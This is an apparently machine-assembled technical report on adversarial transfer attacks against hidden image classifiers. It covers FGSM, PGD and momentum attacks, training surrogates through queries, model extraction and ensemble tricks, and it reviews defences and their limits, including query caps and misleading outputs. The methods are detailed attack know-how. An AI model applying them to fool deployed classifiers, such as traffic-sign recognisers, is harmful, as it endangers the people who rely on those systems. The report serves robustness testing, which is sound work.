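# Transfer attacks on hidden image classifiers, and defences that randomise the network at run time

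## Image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and hidden models

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a class, such as a digit or a type of road sign. Neural networks do this well, but small, deliberately computed changes to the pixels can make them misclassify pictures that people still recognise easily. A change computed for one network often fools another too. A transfer attack exploits this by computing the change on a model the attacker has full access to (the surrogate) and submitting the altered picture to a model whose weights and structure the attacker cannot see (the hidden model). Papers also call the hidden model the target or victim model, and the surrogate the substitute or source model. Some defences change the hidden network between queries, for instance by switching among separately trained copies of some of its layers.

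### From pixels to a class

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, write a neural network as a chain of n functions, one per layer:

$$F(x) = f_n(\theta_n, f_{n-1}(\theta_{n-1}, \dots f_1(\theta_1, x)))$$

The image x is a list of pixel values, and the weights θ are the numbers that training adjusts. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network converts these scores into probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

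Many image networks rely on convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input and records each filter's response at every position. Each filter produces one map of responses, called a feature channel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network of this kind to classify digits in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It has a convolutional layer with 32 filters and another with 64, each followed by a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in every 2×2 square. After these comes a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, each of which takes all the values from the last pooling step as input. Larger networks have many more layers, and it is convenient to treat a run of consecutive layers as one unit, called a block.

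In the literature on switching defences, "channel" means something much larger than a feature map. *Block Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses it for one of several parallel copies of a block, each with its own weights, of which only one runs at a time. Each of the five channels in that paper's experiments contained all of a network's convolutional layers and its first fully connected layer. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) uses the word in the same way. This report calls each such copy a branch.

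Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image instead. This gives one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation requires the weights, so an attacker who cannot see the hidden model uses a surrogate.

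### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image that a model misclassifies although it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. The difference between the two images is called the perturbation, and its direction matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise roughly sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

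The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker may change the image. In most work on images, it is the maximum change to each pixel value (an ℓ∞ bound). Digital images usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 levels in either direction. A value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because values cannot fall below 0. In a colour image, the limit applies separately to each pixel's red, green and blue values.

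Papers use different scales for the perturbation budget, so it is easy to misread one by a factor of 255. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, write ε = 8 where others write 8/255. Mądry and colleagues used 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 for colour photographs, but 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 levels, for handwritten digits. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to 16 levels or fewer, on the ground that people see such a perturbation as slight noise, if they see it at all. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who is allowed to change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label reliably. Some papers limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the ℓ2 norm) rather than the change per pixel, and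 the two kinds of budget are not interchangeable.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a simple calculation to explain why changing pixel values by 8 levels out of 255 can be enough to fool a classifier. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, its weights have an average magnitude of m, and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the shift is about 96 times the average weight magnitude, although no value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise has no such effect because its positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies because designers make them close enough to linear for ease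 of training.

### Computing the perturbation: FGSM and PGD

The same paper turns this argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

L is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the full perturbation budget.

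Suppose an image has three grey pixels with the values (120, 60, 200), and a classifier chooses between two classes by computing

z = 0.05·x₁ − 0.08·x₂ + 0.02·x₃ − 4.6

The classifier picks the correct class when z is positive. Here z = 0.6, so the probability of the correct class is about 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is about (−0.018, +0.028, −0.007), so the signs are (−, +, −). With a budget of 8 levels, FGSM produces the image (112, 68, 192). For this image, z is −0.6, the probability of the correct class falls to 0.35 and the loss rises to 1.04, so the classifier picks the wrong class.

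In this toy case one step is the best attack possible, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. In a deep network the signs change as the image moves, and it pays to recompute them along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does so in steps of a smaller size α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for clipping, which follows each step and resets any pixel beyond the budget to the nearest allowed value. With α = 2, the three-pixel image goes to (118, 62, 198) after one step and (112, 68, 192) after four. A fifth step would lead to (110, 70, 190), but clipping returns it to (112, 68, 192). Kurakin and colleagues, who called an early version the basic iterative method, started from the unaltered image, while Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the budget. Both variants are sometimes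 called I-FGSM.

These methods are very effective against an undefended model that the attacker can see. After standard training, the digit classifier described above reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary images and 6.4% on images perturbed with FGSM. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) reports that PGD can make an undefended network misclassify every image in a test set.

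Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which count any wrong label as a success. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong label, say t. The attacker then lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for the correct class, so the plus sign becomes a minus and t takes the place of y:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, t))\right)$$

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks matters a good deal when many classes are similar. Kurakin and colleagues note that an untargeted attack may only make the model confuse one breed of sled dog with another, so they also aimed at the class the model considered least likely. Success rates for the two goals are not comparable. In the *Block Switching* experiments, for example, an attack succeeds only if the network outputs the chosen label, so an image that receives some other wrong label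 counts as a failure.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights and gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks that the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks when the attacker runs them directly on the deployed classifier.

In a query-based attack, the attacker submits an image, alters it based on the model's output and submits it again. If the hidden model returns scores or probabilities, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. The ZOO attack, which *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes, does this by finite differences, changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. If the model returns only a label, the attacker has less information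 but can still mount an attack. The threat model in *GuidedRay* (2026) is typical of this setting. It gives the attacker the top label for each query, a fixed number of queries and at least one reference image that the model already assigns to the desired class.

In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts the image without querying the hidden model, a condition that Awad and colleagues state explicitly. The attacker may still have queried the model earlier to collect labels for training the surrogate.

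Papers classify attacks on hidden models differently. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) divides them into transfer-based and query-based attacks, whereas *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists three types because it counts attacks that use scores and attacks that use labels separately. The term "black-box" covers all of them. NIST adds a grey-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Many transfer experiments belong in that category in practice, because the surrogate shares its design or training data with the hidden model.

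Transfer matters most when a classifier's interface limits or records queries. Papernot and colleagues observe that attackers who make many queries are easy to detect, and an operator can also cap queries or charge for them. A cap's effect on query-based attacks depends on how low it is, since recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. A cap does not hinder the crafting stage of a transfer attack, which takes place entirely on the attacker's own machine, and the finished image needs only one submission. Papernot and colleagues showed that transfer attacks were a practical concern by attacking classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, using only the labels these services returned.

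Transfer attacks are convenient, but *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that they carry no guarantee of success, and they can work far less often on the hidden model than on the surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed perturbations on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with a budget of 16/255. The iterated attack fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, but VGG-16, a convolutional network of a different design, on only 36.5%. The 36.5% is the transfer rate, the share of images perturbed on the surrogate that the hidden model misclassifies. One-step FGSM did worse on the surrogate (49.2%) but better on VGG-16 (54.6%), so an attack's strength on a visible model is a poor guide to its strength on a hidden one.

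### Test sets and measures of accuracy

Four image datasets recur in this literature. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits in ten classes, each a small grey image of 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, but its images are harder to classify. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, including 10,000 for testing. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which is closer to an application where errors could be dangerous, has 51,840 images in 43 classes (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012). According to the official page, *GTSRB dataset*, its training images come in tracks of 30 pictures of the same physical sign. Dividing these images at random between a surrogate's training and test data therefore puts near-copies in both.

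ImageNet is the largest, with photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. Transfer studies often use a small part of it. Awad and colleagues drew 2,000 images, two per class, and the comparison of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 above used 1,000. With samples of this size, differences of a percentage point or two between attacks deserve little weight.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that it labels correctly. The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which the developer perturbs the training images with an attack such as PGD and trains the network to label them correctly. The developer recomputes the perturbations as the weights change, so training keeps lowering the loss on the worst images the attack can find.

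Robust accuracy means little without the attack and, for a transfer attack, the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255 in several ways:

| Images given to the network | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on an independent copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
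| PGD, 7 steps, on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the network itself | 45.8% |

An attack built on an ordinarily trained surrogate barely lowers the hidden model's accuracy. With the same budget and number of steps, an attack built on a surrogate trained in the same way as the hidden model lowers it by more than 20 percentage points. An evaluator who tried only the ordinary surrogate would have concluded that transfer attacks posed almost no threat to this network.

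## Training a surrogate to imitate the hidden model

An attacker can download a public pretrained model to use as a surrogate, train a surrogate on public data similar to the hidden model's training data, or train one on labels that the hidden model returns. Downloading takes almost no resources, and the hidden model's operator sees no sign of it. Training on public data takes images, labels and computing time. Training on the hidden model's labels takes queries, which the operator may limit, but only this method gives the attacker information about the particular model under attack. Attackers can also combine methods, for instance by fine-tuning a downloaded model with a few thousand queries.

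A hidden model is easiest to imitate when it always produces the same output for the same image, as it does in nearly all the experiments below. A network that changes between queries can return different labels for the same image.

### Public models and public data

The main risk with a downloaded model is that it differs too much from the hidden one. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the iterated attack on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 on 36.5% of images but ViT on only 7.5%. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches instead of sliding filters across it. An attacker who doesn't know the hidden model's architecture can't tell which rate to expect.

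It is also unclear whether the attacker should pick a surrogate that is hard to fool. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their robustness to white-box attack and compares this with how well perturbations computed on them transfer. The correlation ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. Correlations near ±0.5 would not be negligible, however, so it is safer to conclude that the effect has no consistent direction.

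A transfer test becomes unrealistic if the surrogate's training data is too similar to the hidden model's. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, point out that most published transfer experiments train the surrogate and the hidden model on the same data and the same classes. To avoid this, they collected about two million images from sources such as Flickr and Google and trained surrogates on small groups of classes, with about 1,000 images per class. They then trained a perturbation generator against these surrogates and tested its output on ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

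Attacks using a single two-class surrogate reduced accuracy by an average of 20.5%. With three surrogates of different architectures, the drop was 33.6% when each had two classes and 53.9% when each had 24. When the same three architectures shared the hidden models' training data and all 1,000 classes, the drop was 57.8%. Sharing the data and classes made a larger difference for one set of four architectures, increasing the drop from 58.1% to 71.9%. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the data from that of the number of classes, because both changed together, but they suggest that standard benchmarks overstate what an outsider could achieve.

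### Jacobian-based augmentation

Papernot and colleagues designed their attack for someone who has no large labelled dataset and sees only the hidden model's labels. It works as follows:

1. Collect a small seed set of typical images, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a small convolutional network.
3. Send the images to the hidden model and record its labels.
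4. Train the surrogate on these images and labels.
5. Create a new image from each existing one, add the new images to the set and return to step 3.

The new images come from the surrogate's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of each pixel on each class output. If S_ρ is the set of images in round ρ, the next set is

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho$$

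F is the surrogate, Õ(x) is the hidden model's label for x, and J_F(x)[Õ(x)] is the row of the surrogate's Jacobian for that label. The step size λ was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose three pixels have the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the hidden model labels the image a 7. If the derivatives of the surrogate's output for 7 are (0.3, −1.2, 0.05), each pixel moves by 0.1, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative, so the new image is (0.3, 0.4, 1.0).

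The step resembles FGSM, but its purpose is to find useful training images. It moves an image in a direction that changes the surrogate's output. The hidden model then labels the new image, which confirms or corrects the surrogate's prediction. Papernot and colleagues also tried creating new images by adding random noise, but surrogates trained on those images failed to learn.

The set doubles in every round, so n seed images require n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds, that is 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. To slow this growth, the attacker can run the first σ rounds in full and then extend only κ randomly chosen images per round, which takes n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries. The attacker can also reverse the sign of λ every few rounds.

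The researchers also uploaded MNIST digits to three commercial services and had each train a classifier. They were attacking their own digit classifiers, but did not control how the services built them. The MetaMind model misclassified 84.2% of the perturbed digits when the seed set was 150 MNIST test images, and 78.7% when it was 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. With 800 queries and logistic regression (a model with no hidden layers) as the surrogate, the misclassification rate was 96.2% on the Amazon model and 88.9% on the Google model. With both refinements and 2,000 queries, the rates were 95.8% and 97.7%.

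These figures are mainly of historical interest because the task was easy and the perturbation budget was large, at 0.3 of the full pixel range. The hosted models were also weak by MNIST standards, with 92% to 95% accuracy on unaltered digits, and Amazon's was a logistic regression.

In the same paper, Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a digit classifier with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 10.1% of images when computed on the classifier itself, but on 38.5% when computed on a surrogate. They attribute this to gradient masking, meaning that the training had reduced the gradients the direct attack relies on without removing the errors themselves. The surrogate had learned only from labels, so its gradients remained useful. When they trained with a budget of 0.3, both attacks succeeded on less than 2% of images. A tester with full access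 to a model should therefore run a transfer attack as well as a white-box one, because a higher success rate for the transfer attack is a sign that the model's gradients are misleading.

### What later attacks changed

According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers used the Papernot attack to show that their own defences were robust in a black-box setting. Such results are now weak evidence of robustness, because the attack mostly failed against undefended classifiers in a later test. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran it against undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 150,000 queries, and it succeeded only 7% to 11% of the time.

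The paper's own method reached a 71% success rate under the same conditions, with 150,000 queries. The method uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to produce 200,000 pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name. It trains the surrogate on these pictures first and uses the hidden model's labels only to refine it. The surrogate had 80.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before any queries and 87.9% after 200,000. The paper also reports a 99.3% success rate at 200,000 queries, which is hard to reconcile with 71% at 150,000, so the lower figure is safer to cite.

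The number of queries needed has also fallen. Attacks that used only artificial images often needed millions. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, used generated images, a surrogate pretrained on ImageNet and active learning, which selects the images whose labels should be most informative. With 10,000 queries, their surrogate gave the same label as a CIFAR-10 classifier on 78.6% of test images.

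*Contract And Conquer* builds a separate surrogate for each image. The attacker labels 300 images, made up of the image under attack and its nearest neighbours in a random sample, and trains a small network on them. If a perturbation that fools this network fails on the hidden model, the attacker adds the failed image to the training data, narrows the search region and tries again. The method succeeded on all 100 test images for each hidden model, and needed an average of 488 queries per image for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

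The paper proves that the procedure succeeds within a fixed number of rounds if the surrogate fits all its training images with a minimum margin, its gradients are bounded and every attack on it succeeds. However, the perturbations were large, with an average maximum change per pixel of 0.153 on ImageNet, or about 39 levels on the 0–255 scale. Each new image also requires more queries. Twenty images take nearly 10,000, which would be enough to train a general surrogate that the attacker could reuse indefinitely.

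### Fidelity and transfer

Researchers who study model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers, usually judge a copy by its fidelity. This is the share of test images on which the surrogate F and the hidden model O give the same label:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(F(x_i) = O(x_i)\right)$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) explains that fidelity differs from accuracy because the aim is to reproduce the hidden model's predictions even where they are wrong. An exact copy is much harder to achieve. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that for a network with d inputs and one layer of h units, the number of queries needed for an exact copy must grow at least in proportion to d·h. A digit classifier with only 16 such units has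 12,544 weights in that layer.

A surrogate can have high fidelity to the hidden model simply because both are usually right. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of images must agree on at least 90% of them, even if neither has learned anything from the other. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports one case in which the surrogate matched 98.4% of the hidden model's correct answers but only 21.1% of its errors, so it had mostly learned the task and little about the hidden model in particular.

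Transfer depends on how the two models behave on perturbed images, and their agreement on ordinary images is a poor predictor of this. Oliynyk and colleagues measured transfer rates between 0% and 16% with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the surrogate's label. They suspect the perturbations were too small. An image that has only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary can easily remain on the correct side of the hidden model's. Larger perturbations would probably have transferred more often.

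The evidence on whether more accurate surrogates transfer better is mixed. Papernot and colleagues saw no strong correlation. On traffic signs, a surrogate with 60.1% accuracy transferred about as well as two with 71.4%, or better. But across the nine surrogate architectures they compared on digits, the correlation between the published accuracy and transfer rates is about 0.88. Much of this correlation comes from three networks without convolutional layers, which did badly on both measures. Shi and colleagues found that transfer peaked within the first five passes through the generated pictures and then declined, while accuracy kept rising. A tester who keeps only the most accurate version of a surrogate may therefore discard the version whose attacks transfer best.

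Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) argue in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* that a limited set of queries leaves much of a surrogate's behaviour undetermined. They found that surrogates with similar fidelity could differ considerably in other respects, such as fairness between groups. They did not measure transfer, but their argument also applies to it and is a reason to train several surrogates instead of one.

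Published transfer rates are also hard to compare. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on extracting image classifiers and lists 12 that measured transfer, with perturbation budgets from 0.01 to 0.9. Some definitions of the transfer rate include only images that fool the surrogate, while others include every perturbed image.

### Choices for a tester

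The surrogate's data has a large effect on fidelity. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the hidden model was a ResNet-34 with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the surrogates were ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet. They saw only labels, and the queries were random selections from each source:

| Images sent to the hidden model | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
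| CIFAR-10 training images | 82.5% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| CINIC-10, a separate dataset with the same classes | 71.5% | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Pictures from a diffusion model | 66.3% | 73.4% | 77.3% |

The top row is a worst case for the defender, and the other two are closer to what an outsider could do. A test report should say which case it covers, because papers label the data inconsistently. Some say a surrogate was trained on the original data even when it was trained on a different half of the same dataset. Measured fidelity also depends on the test images. The surrogates trained on 45,000 generated pictures agreed with the hidden model on 92.9% of other generated pictures but on only 77.3% of real CIFAR-10 images.

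Knowing the hidden architecture is of limited help in choosing a surrogate. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ResNet-18 surrogate reached higher fidelity than a pretrained ResNet-34 (82.5% against 78.7%), although the hidden model was itself a ResNet-34. A small network without pretraining reached 51.0%. Oliynyk and colleagues advise matching the surrogate's size to the amount of data the attacker has, not to the hidden model. The architecture family still affects transfer, as the low rate from ResNet-50 to ViT shows. If the hidden architecture is unknown, the tester should try at least one convolutional network and one transformer.

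An attacker learns more from full scores than from labels. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 surrogate built with 5,000 queries reached 81.5% accuracy using labels and 88.8% using scores. Returning only labels therefore makes imitation harder but does not prevent it.

Extra queries bring diminishing returns. In the top row of the table, going from 1,000 to 10,000 queries adds 8.5 percentage points of fidelity, and the next 35,000 add only 2.4. Jalwana and colleagues measured how queries affected attack success. They altered images to lie close to the hidden model's decision boundary and used its labels to train two-class surrogates. With 10,000 such images per class, the attack improved by only 5.1% over the version without queries. A tester with a small query allowance may gain more from a better pretrained model or better images.

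### Defences against imitation

An operator can try to spoil the surrogate's training data. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defences set to change about 1% of the returned labels, which they considered acceptable for honest users. In most cases, the surrogate's performance fell by no more than one percentage point.

Luan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Neural Fortresses*, treat suspicious queries differently from ordinary ones. Their network has several exits, each able to return a prediction. They train it so that images resembling its normal input leave at late exits, with accurate answers, while unfamiliar images leave at random early exits, with misleading ones. The training loss for ordinary images is

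$$L_{id} = \sum_i \left[ I(X; Z_i) - I(Z_i; Y) + \alpha_i K(i) H(V_i(x)) \right]$$

Z_i is the features at exit i, and I(·;·) is mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity gives about another. Minimising this loss makes the features keep information about the label Y and discard other details of the image X. For unfamiliar images, the two information terms swap signs, so the features keep irrelevant detail and lose the information that would identify the class. The last term uses the entropy H, a measure of the prediction's uncertainty, to steer familiar and unfamiliar images towards different exits.

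Luan and colleagues measured the accuracy of ResNet-18 surrogates that an attacker trained without real data, and compared their defence with an earlier one called MeCo:

| Dataset and output | No defence | MeCo | Dynamic Neural Fortresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, scores | 87.4% | 51.7% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10, labels | 84.7% | 76.9% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-100, scores | 58.7% | 29.6% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100, labels | 72.6% | 59.3% | 53.0% |

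The defence is far more effective against attackers who see scores than against those who see only labels. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained on labels still reaches 76.5% accuracy, about the same as against MeCo. These figures measure the surrogate's accuracy, not how well attacks transfer, and attacks built on the traffic-sign surrogates described above transferred well even though those surrogates were only 60% to 71% accurate.

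The defence also depends on recognising the attacker's images as unfamiliar. Oliynyk and colleagues observe that a monitor should not flag images that resemble a service's normal input, since that would penalise honest users, and an attacker can now generate such images easily. An attacker who uses a downloaded surrogate sends no training queries, so the early exits cannot distort its training.

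## Crafting perturbations that carry over to another model

An iterated attack can beat FGSM on the surrogate and still transfer worse, as the earlier ResNet-50 results showed. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) measured this effect on ImageNet, using a budget of 16/255 and a convolutional network, Inception v3, as the surrogate. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, the success rate rose from 72.3% to 100% on Inception v3 but fell from 28.2% to 22.8% on its successor, Inception v4.

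Dong and colleagues explain this as overfitting. Two networks trained on the same task have similar decision boundaries around an image, but each also has its own small, irregular regions of high loss. An iterated attack greedily increases the loss at each step and easily ends in one of these regions, which the hidden model does not share. They compare crafting a perturbation to training a model, with the surrogates as training data and the hidden model as test data. Most of the remedies below have a counterpart in ordinary training, such as a steadier optimiser, augmented images or more data.

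### Momentum and neighbouring gradients

The momentum attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu g^t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})\right)$$

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) gives every step's gradient equal weight, and μ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Suppose one pixel's normalised gradient is 0.004, 0.003 and then −0.002 over three steps. The plain attack moves the pixel up twice and then down. With μ = 1 the running total is 0.004, 0.007 and 0.005, so the momentum attack moves it up all three times. A brief reversal, which may reflect only a local quirk of the surrogate, doesn't change the direction.

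With Inception v3 as the surrogate, momentum raised the transfer rate to Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and to ResNet-152 from 16.2% to 35.6%. The attack still fooled Inception v3 on every image. Transfer peaked at a decay factor of about μ = 1, where the attack adds up all past gradients equally.

Part of the gain from momentum may come from using more of the budget. The usual step size is the budget divided by the number of steps, so with ten steps and a budget of 16 levels, each step is 1.6 levels. A pixel that moves up seven times and down three times ends only 6.4 levels from where it started, while one that always moves the same way ends 16 levels away. Dong and colleagues mention the larger Euclidean length of momentum perturbations as a possible second explanation.

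Later attacks in this family replace the single gradient with an average over several points near the current image:

$$\bar g^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t + r_k, y)$$

Each r_k is a small random offset, and the attacker feeds the average into the momentum rule. The aim is to reach a flat region, where the loss stays high if the image changes slightly. The hidden model's loss surface differs a little from the surrogate's, so a flat region is more likely than a narrow peak to have high loss on both.

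This idea has produced large gains. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of images and the transformer ViT on 14.5%. VMI-FGSM, which averages over neighbours, reached 70.8% and 31.9%. MEF, which also searches for the worst nearby points and raises the loss there, reached 95.3% and 68.4%.

### Averaging over altered copies of the image

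Instead of adding small offsets, the attacker can resize, shift or distort the image before computing each gradient:

$$\bar g^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(\theta, T_k(x^t), y)$$

T_k is a random transformation, and the gradient is backpropagated through it to the original pixels. Early methods use simple transformations. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image, SIM multiplies its pixel values by several scale factors, and Admix blends in a small portion of an image from another class. TIM is designed to produce a perturbation that works on shifted copies of the image, and it blurs the gradient with a Gaussian kernel instead of computing every copy. More recent methods act on parts of the image. BSR cuts it into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them, while DeCoWA warps it elastically.

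In *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe the altered copies of an image as an implicit ensemble, because applying the surrogate f to a transformed image is equivalent to applying a slightly different model, f∘T_k, to the original. A perturbation that works on all these models depends less on how the surrogate responds to one exact arrangement of pixels. But the copies must produce different responses in the network's early layers, or their gradients will repeat one another.

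An attack can look better than a rival only because it uses more copies (N). Liu and colleagues varied N from 10 to 101 and found that success generally rose with it, although some methods soon stopped improving. They fixed N at 21 for all methods in their main comparison. With that setting, ten steps require 210 gradient calculations, compared with ten for MI-FGSM.

Attacks in this family have improved so quickly that old test results are misleading. In 2017, MI-FGSM, using Inception v3 as the surrogate, fooled three adversarially trained ImageNet networks on 15.1%, 15.2% and 7.8% of images. Liu and colleagues later attacked the same networks with the same surrogate, the same ten steps and the same budget of 16/255. Their method, which stretches parts of the image and then changes its perspective, succeeded on 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7%. The two papers used different images and the newer attack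 takes about 21 times as much computation, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

### Attacking several surrogates together

An image that fools several different networks is more likely to exploit something that they share with the hidden model. To attack K surrogates at once, Dong and colleagues average their logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities:

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k l_k(x), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

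The attack averages the surrogate networks' logits, computes the cross-entropy loss from that average, and applies the momentum rule. In a test that held out Inception v3 and attacked three other networks together, averaging logits fooled Inception v3 on 87.9% of images, compared with 83.3% for averaging probabilities and 81.9% for averaging losses. The best single surrogate among the three reached 69.8%. Averaging logits also gave the best transfer rate when each of the other three networks was held out.

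*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that attacks combining momentum with several surrogate models won both the untargeted and the targeted tracks of a 2017 contest. The untargeted entry averaged the logits of eight networks, four of which had some form of adversarial training.

Adding more surrogates of the same kind helps less when the target has a different architecture. In the benchmark, attacking four convolutional networks together fooled ViT on 32.2% of images, about twice the rate from ResNet-50 alone. BSR reached 54.3% using only ResNet-50. A tester with limited computing time should therefore add a good transformation before adding a fourth convolutional surrogate. An attacker can also combine the two methods by averaging the surrogates' logits for each transformed copy.

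### Attacks on intermediate features

The attacks so far all aim at the surrogate's final output. Feature-level attacks aim at an earlier layer, on the theory that different networks detect similar shapes and parts even if they combine them differently. The simplest version pushes the features of the perturbed image as far as possible from those of the original. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) is more selective and lowers a weighted sum of the features:

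$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \sum_j w_j h_j(x^t)\right)\right)$$

h_j is the j-th feature value at the chosen layer. Its weight w_j is the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to that feature, averaged over many randomly masked copies of the original image. Masking removes different details in each copy, so features that matter only because of an incidental detail receive little weight. The attack then suppresses features that consistently support the correct class.

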